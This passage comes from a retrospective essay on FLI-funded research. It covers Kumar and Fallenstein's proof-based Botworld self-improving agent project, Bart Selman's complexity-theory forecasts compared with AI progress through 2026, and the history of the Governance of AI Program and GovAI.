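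Fallenstein and Kumar had earlier carried out a single step of this kind on a computer in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). They worked in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language that several theorem provers use. They added the assumption that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, which let them build a mathematical model of a copy of HOL inside HOL and then show that a statement is true in HOL if the copy proves it. But the copy lacks the extra assumption, so it can't do the same for a further copy.

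The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, explained in *New paper* (2015) that this result makes it possible to implement model polymorphism, the approach that Kumar chose for his FLI project. It replaces the numbers 100, 99, 98 with a letter, κ, that stands for an unspecified level:

T(κ+1) proves: for every *n*, if T(κ) proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*) is true

If φ(*n*) means "action *n* is safe", then a parent at level κ+1 can accept all the child's safety proofs at once. Creighton describes this as proving an action safe for an arbitrary number of further steps, without giving the proof system the number. Because the proof contains no number that counts down to zero, a child can write the same kind of proof about its own successor. But the researchers have to assume an infinite series of those extremely large sets instead of one. Kumar and Fallenstein call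 both methods partial solutions.

### The Botworld test

The FLI project was meant to test whether this worked in detail. It used Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The task was to construct a robot that could change itself into a new robot of the same general design and prove the new one safe. "Safe" could mean, for instance, that a particular robot survives.

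The robot's program had two parts. A sophisticated "suggester", which nobody had to trust, would propose a command with a proof that the command was no worse than a default. A simple "verifier" would check the proof, and the robot would carry out the default if the check failed. KeYmaera X similarly divides its work between a large search program and a small core.

By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had described Botworld formally, designed the two-part program and proved part of its correctness. They had not finished the library for model polymorphism. The suggester's proofs had to contain a complete copy of Botworld, including the robot's goals, written in the theorem prover's internal copy of its own logic. The time the existing software took to produce this copy grew faster than the number of definitions. The researchers also lacked a verified way for a program to run another program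 it had just received, so they pasted the suggester's code into the robot's program.

They estimated that a self-improving robot would need another four person-years of work, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. One of these tools was CakeML, a programming language that Kumar helped to create and whose compiler has its own correctness proof. Platzer's group also uses it to turn proved monitors into code that can run on a real machine. FLI's $36,750 could not have paid for four years of work. Kumar told Creighton in 2019 that the proof had been a massive undertaking. He said the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned what a prototype would require, but he did not report a finished robot.

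Even if the robot had been finished, people would still have had to define "safe". In the interview, Kumar treats this as a largely separate question, because an agent must reliably do *something* before it matters what it does. In their slides, he and Fallenstein say more bluntly that proofs about AI are premature because nobody has specified clearly enough what an AI system should do.

Kumar also suggested MIRI's logical inductors as an alternative to model polymorphism. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It can become confident that a proof system will not produce a contradiction within a given length of proof, without proving it. The Botworld robot could not have used this confidence because its verifier accepted only proofs. Kumar and Fallenstein listed a design that could use such confidence as future work.

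## Bart Selman and the Governance of AI Program: forecasting and policy

FLI recommended $24,950 for Bart Selman's project, *Scaling-up AI Systems: Insights From Computational Complexity* (Revathi Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Bart Selman*). Selman planned to use complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, to predict whether machines could go beyond human level in different kinds of thinking, and if so, how far and how quickly.

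### What counts as reasoning

Selman defines reasoning as combining known pieces of information to draw conclusions or produce new information. In Creighton's example, people who see players kicking a ball around a field recognize them as soccer players, and so could the AI systems of 2018. But people can also infer that someone cycling down a city street in a soccer outfit plays soccer, even without seeing a ball or field, because they have background knowledge about what people wear and why. Creighton thought AI systems probably couldn't make this inference.

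The inference about the cyclist is an example of abduction, which goes from the evidence to its most plausible explanation. The inference can be wrong, because the cyclist may only be a fan. The article also mentions deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and induction, which draws a general rule from particular cases. It describes all three as typical of human thought and contrasts them with pattern recognition, the basis of machine learning.

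Induction doesn't fit this division, because a classifier that learns from labelled pictures also draws a general rule from particular cases. Selman's later work is also hard to place on either side of it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a podcast interview, he describes training a neural network to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Planning a long series of moves is a classic reasoning task. Traditional planning programs could manage about 100 pushes, while Selman's network learned to solve puzzles that needed 1,500 to 2,000.

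### What complexity theory can predict

The satisfiability problem is a puzzle with *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of rules that they must satisfy. A program that tries every combination may need 2^*n* checks. At a billion checks per second, 30 variables take about one second, 60 take 37 years and 100 take 40 trillion years.

A machine 1,000 times faster would finish the 60-variable puzzle in two weeks. In the full 37 years, it could solve one with only about 70 variables, because ten more variables multiply the work by 2^10, or 1,024. A machine a million times faster could handle about 80. For a task that takes *n*² steps, by contrast, a 1,000-fold speed-up allows an input about 32 times as large. An AI system that built itself faster hardware could therefore improve greatly at some tasks and hardly at all at others.

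The figure of 2^*n* is for the worst case, in which the program finds no shortcut. Practical problems are often much easier. Suppose a puzzle has a million variables, and the rules are that if the first is true then so is the second, if the second is true then so is the third, and so on. Once a program sets the first variable to true, it can use the rules to set all the others in about a million steps. Many industrial problems, such as checking the design of a computer chip, contain long chains of this kind and relatively few open choices. When a choice leads to a contradiction, modern solvers also identify the earlier choices that caused it and add a rule against that combination, which can eliminate a vast number of possibilities at once.

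Selman told Creighton that the best reasoning engines could combine millions of facts by 2018, up from 200 or 300 about 25 years earlier. If each added fact doubles the work, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more facts, so faster computers can't explain most of this growth. Much of it must have come from better methods that take advantage of the structure in practical problems.

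The same growth doesn't show that machines are on their way to human-level reasoning, though Creighton treats it as a sign that they are. People gave those engines their facts in a formal language, and the engines worked out the consequences. The difficulty with the cyclist is knowing which of countless facts about clothes, sports and streets are relevant, and an engine could combine ten times as many facts without getting any better at that. In the same interview, Selman says machines are far ahead of people in some areas of mathematics, where they can take billions of reasoning steps, but still behind in everyday reasoning.

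Complexity theory is also little help in predicting when AI will overtake people, because people face the same worst cases. A machine could be better than any human lawyer or biologist without solving any of those cases. Many of the theory's limits are also conjectures. For example, nobody has proved that satisfiability can't be solved quickly in every case. This is the P versus NP problem, which Yam News still listed as open in late November 2026.

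AI systems have recently proved or refuted some of these conjectured limits, which Selman wanted to use to predict AI progress. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two standard assumptions with a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. One assumption was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers takes about *n*² steps. The new method needs about *n*^1.9992, which saves less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers, before any extra overhead. A day later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as satisfiability.

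### Selman's forecast

In July 2018 Selman predicted that people would still find machines "very much lacking in understanding" ten years later. He thought machines would probably have built up the knowledge of a young adult in twenty or thirty years.

Machines have already far exceeded what the ten-year forecast suggests. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals in university programming, while the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, 2026).

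In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems that, unlike contest problems, had no known answers. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The Xena Project (2026) found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

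Outside mathematics, Epoch AI (2026) reports in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. Performance on practical work is more uneven. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

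Whether this disproves the forecast depends on what Selman meant by "understanding". If he meant reasoning as he defined it for Creighton, the forecast was wrong well before its deadline. A proof of an open conjecture combines known facts to reach a new conclusion, and a proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows.

By 2021 Selman had a stricter idea of what counts as understanding. His Sokoban network could solve puzzles that no earlier program could, but it had no general concept of a corner. Human players learn within about a minute that a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The network avoided a particular corner only if a box had got stuck there during training. Selman thought that translation programs, too, understood next to nothing about the texts they translated. Test scores can't settle whether a machine has this kind of understanding, because it could pass every test and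 still lack it. He didn't say how many such gaps would make a system "very much lacking", so the forecast will be hard to score even in 2028.

Selman's forecast that machines will reach a young adult's level of knowledge isn't due for more than a decade. Machines have already reached that level on written exams, so his dates were too late for this kind of knowledge. A young adult also knows how to do many things that no exam covers, and Selman didn't say whether he meant to include them.

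Many others besides Selman also expected slower progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) admits that he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Selman said in 2021 that he had learned never to tell people that deep learning can't do something, because it would surprise him a few years later, but he still put AGI 20 to 25 years away.

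His grant summary, on a page dated 2016, was closer, describing a consensus that AI would reach human level within one or two decades (about 2026 to 2036). The project's main question, how quickly machines would go from human level to far beyond it, remains open. The grant page lists workshops on AI safety but no prediction based on complexity theory.

### Planning without a date

Allan Dafoe of the Governance of AI Program didn't think policy research had to wait for a reliable forecast. He argued that if nobody can confidently rule out a large risk, some people should be working on it. He also worried that, even without further scientific progress, AI could cause mass unemployment, help governments watch their citizens, or reveal the locations of the missile submarines that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate.

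Dafoe made these points in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Creighton acknowledges that her article on the program quotes him from that episode. She relied on Jade Leung, a researcher in the program who was also studying for a doctorate in international relations, for information about its current projects.

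One of the program's three research areas, the technical landscape, covers trends in AI, the properties of advanced systems and how hard they will be to make safe. Some of those properties matter politically. When American officials planned international control of nuclear weapons in the 1940s, they could identify production steps that a country would take only if it was considering a bomb, and inspectors could have monitored the sites where those steps took place. Dafoe pointed out that harmless and dangerous work is much harder to separate in AI, because a system built for a harmless task can often perform a dangerous one.

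AI politics is about what companies, governments and the public do when they pursue their own interests. Dafoe was particularly concerned about arms races, which can start just because one country believes another is racing. In 2018 people often quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin had said it, apparently off the cuff, while talking to Russian students about their science projects, but national security experts took it seriously.

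The third area, AI governance, is the study of what global institutions countries and companies should build, assuming they can cooperate. It covers how to design these institutions, the problems they would have to deal with and the values they should protect.

Leung described two projects to Creighton. One examined China's AI capabilities, official policy and internal politics, and Chinese thinking about safety and cooperation. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report from this project, had already come out in March 2018. The other project looked at how private companies and governments were likely to deal with each other. Leung argued that any plan for governing AI had to include companies, since they led the research and were the only prominent organizations that openly aimed to build AGI. The team was also modelling technology races and mapping the world's AI talent and hardware.

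Leung told Creighton that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term" because the problem was still so uncertain. The article's new title, which dropped the word "regulate", was more accurate than the old one because the program had no regulations to propose.

### From Oxford to London

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says that the Oxford program began in 2017 and that GovAI was founded as its successor in 2018. GovAI left the university in 2021. Its announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, explains that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job and that Oxford would not let him hold both posts. A reader objected that a DeepMind employee would now help lead research on how to regulate companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that staff with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of related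 decisions, and it later published a conflict-of-interest policy.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford and the program's former host, closed on 16 April 2024. According to its website, from 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

GovAI has grown since 2018, when Dafoe spoke of "almost a dozen" people. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, and spent $11.9 million that year. It moved its UK office from Oxford to London in April 2025.

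Its staff now give the kind of specific advice that Leung could not offer in 2018. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Another, Luca Righetti, estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. In one scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar central estimates, but with high uncertainty.

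Leung went into government, where she helped set up the UK's AI Security Institute, became its chief technology officer and advised the prime minister on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and stay on as the institute's vice-chair.

Dafoe had told 80,000 Hours that AI governance would probably have a much more substantial research community in two years. He based this on the recent history of technical AI safety, which he thought was about two years ahead. At the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, a doctoral student and supervisor reportedly discovered that they were both interested in safety, which neither had mentioned to the other. Two years later, technical safety had research agendas and teams at leading companies.

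The growth he expected did happen, but the available figures don't show whether it happened by 2020. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the number of full-time workers in non-technical AI safety, which includes governance, policy and advocacy, at about 100 in 2022 and 500 in 2025. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. Some of them may have already been doing similar work under another name, but that can't explain the new full-time jobs at organizations such as GovAI.
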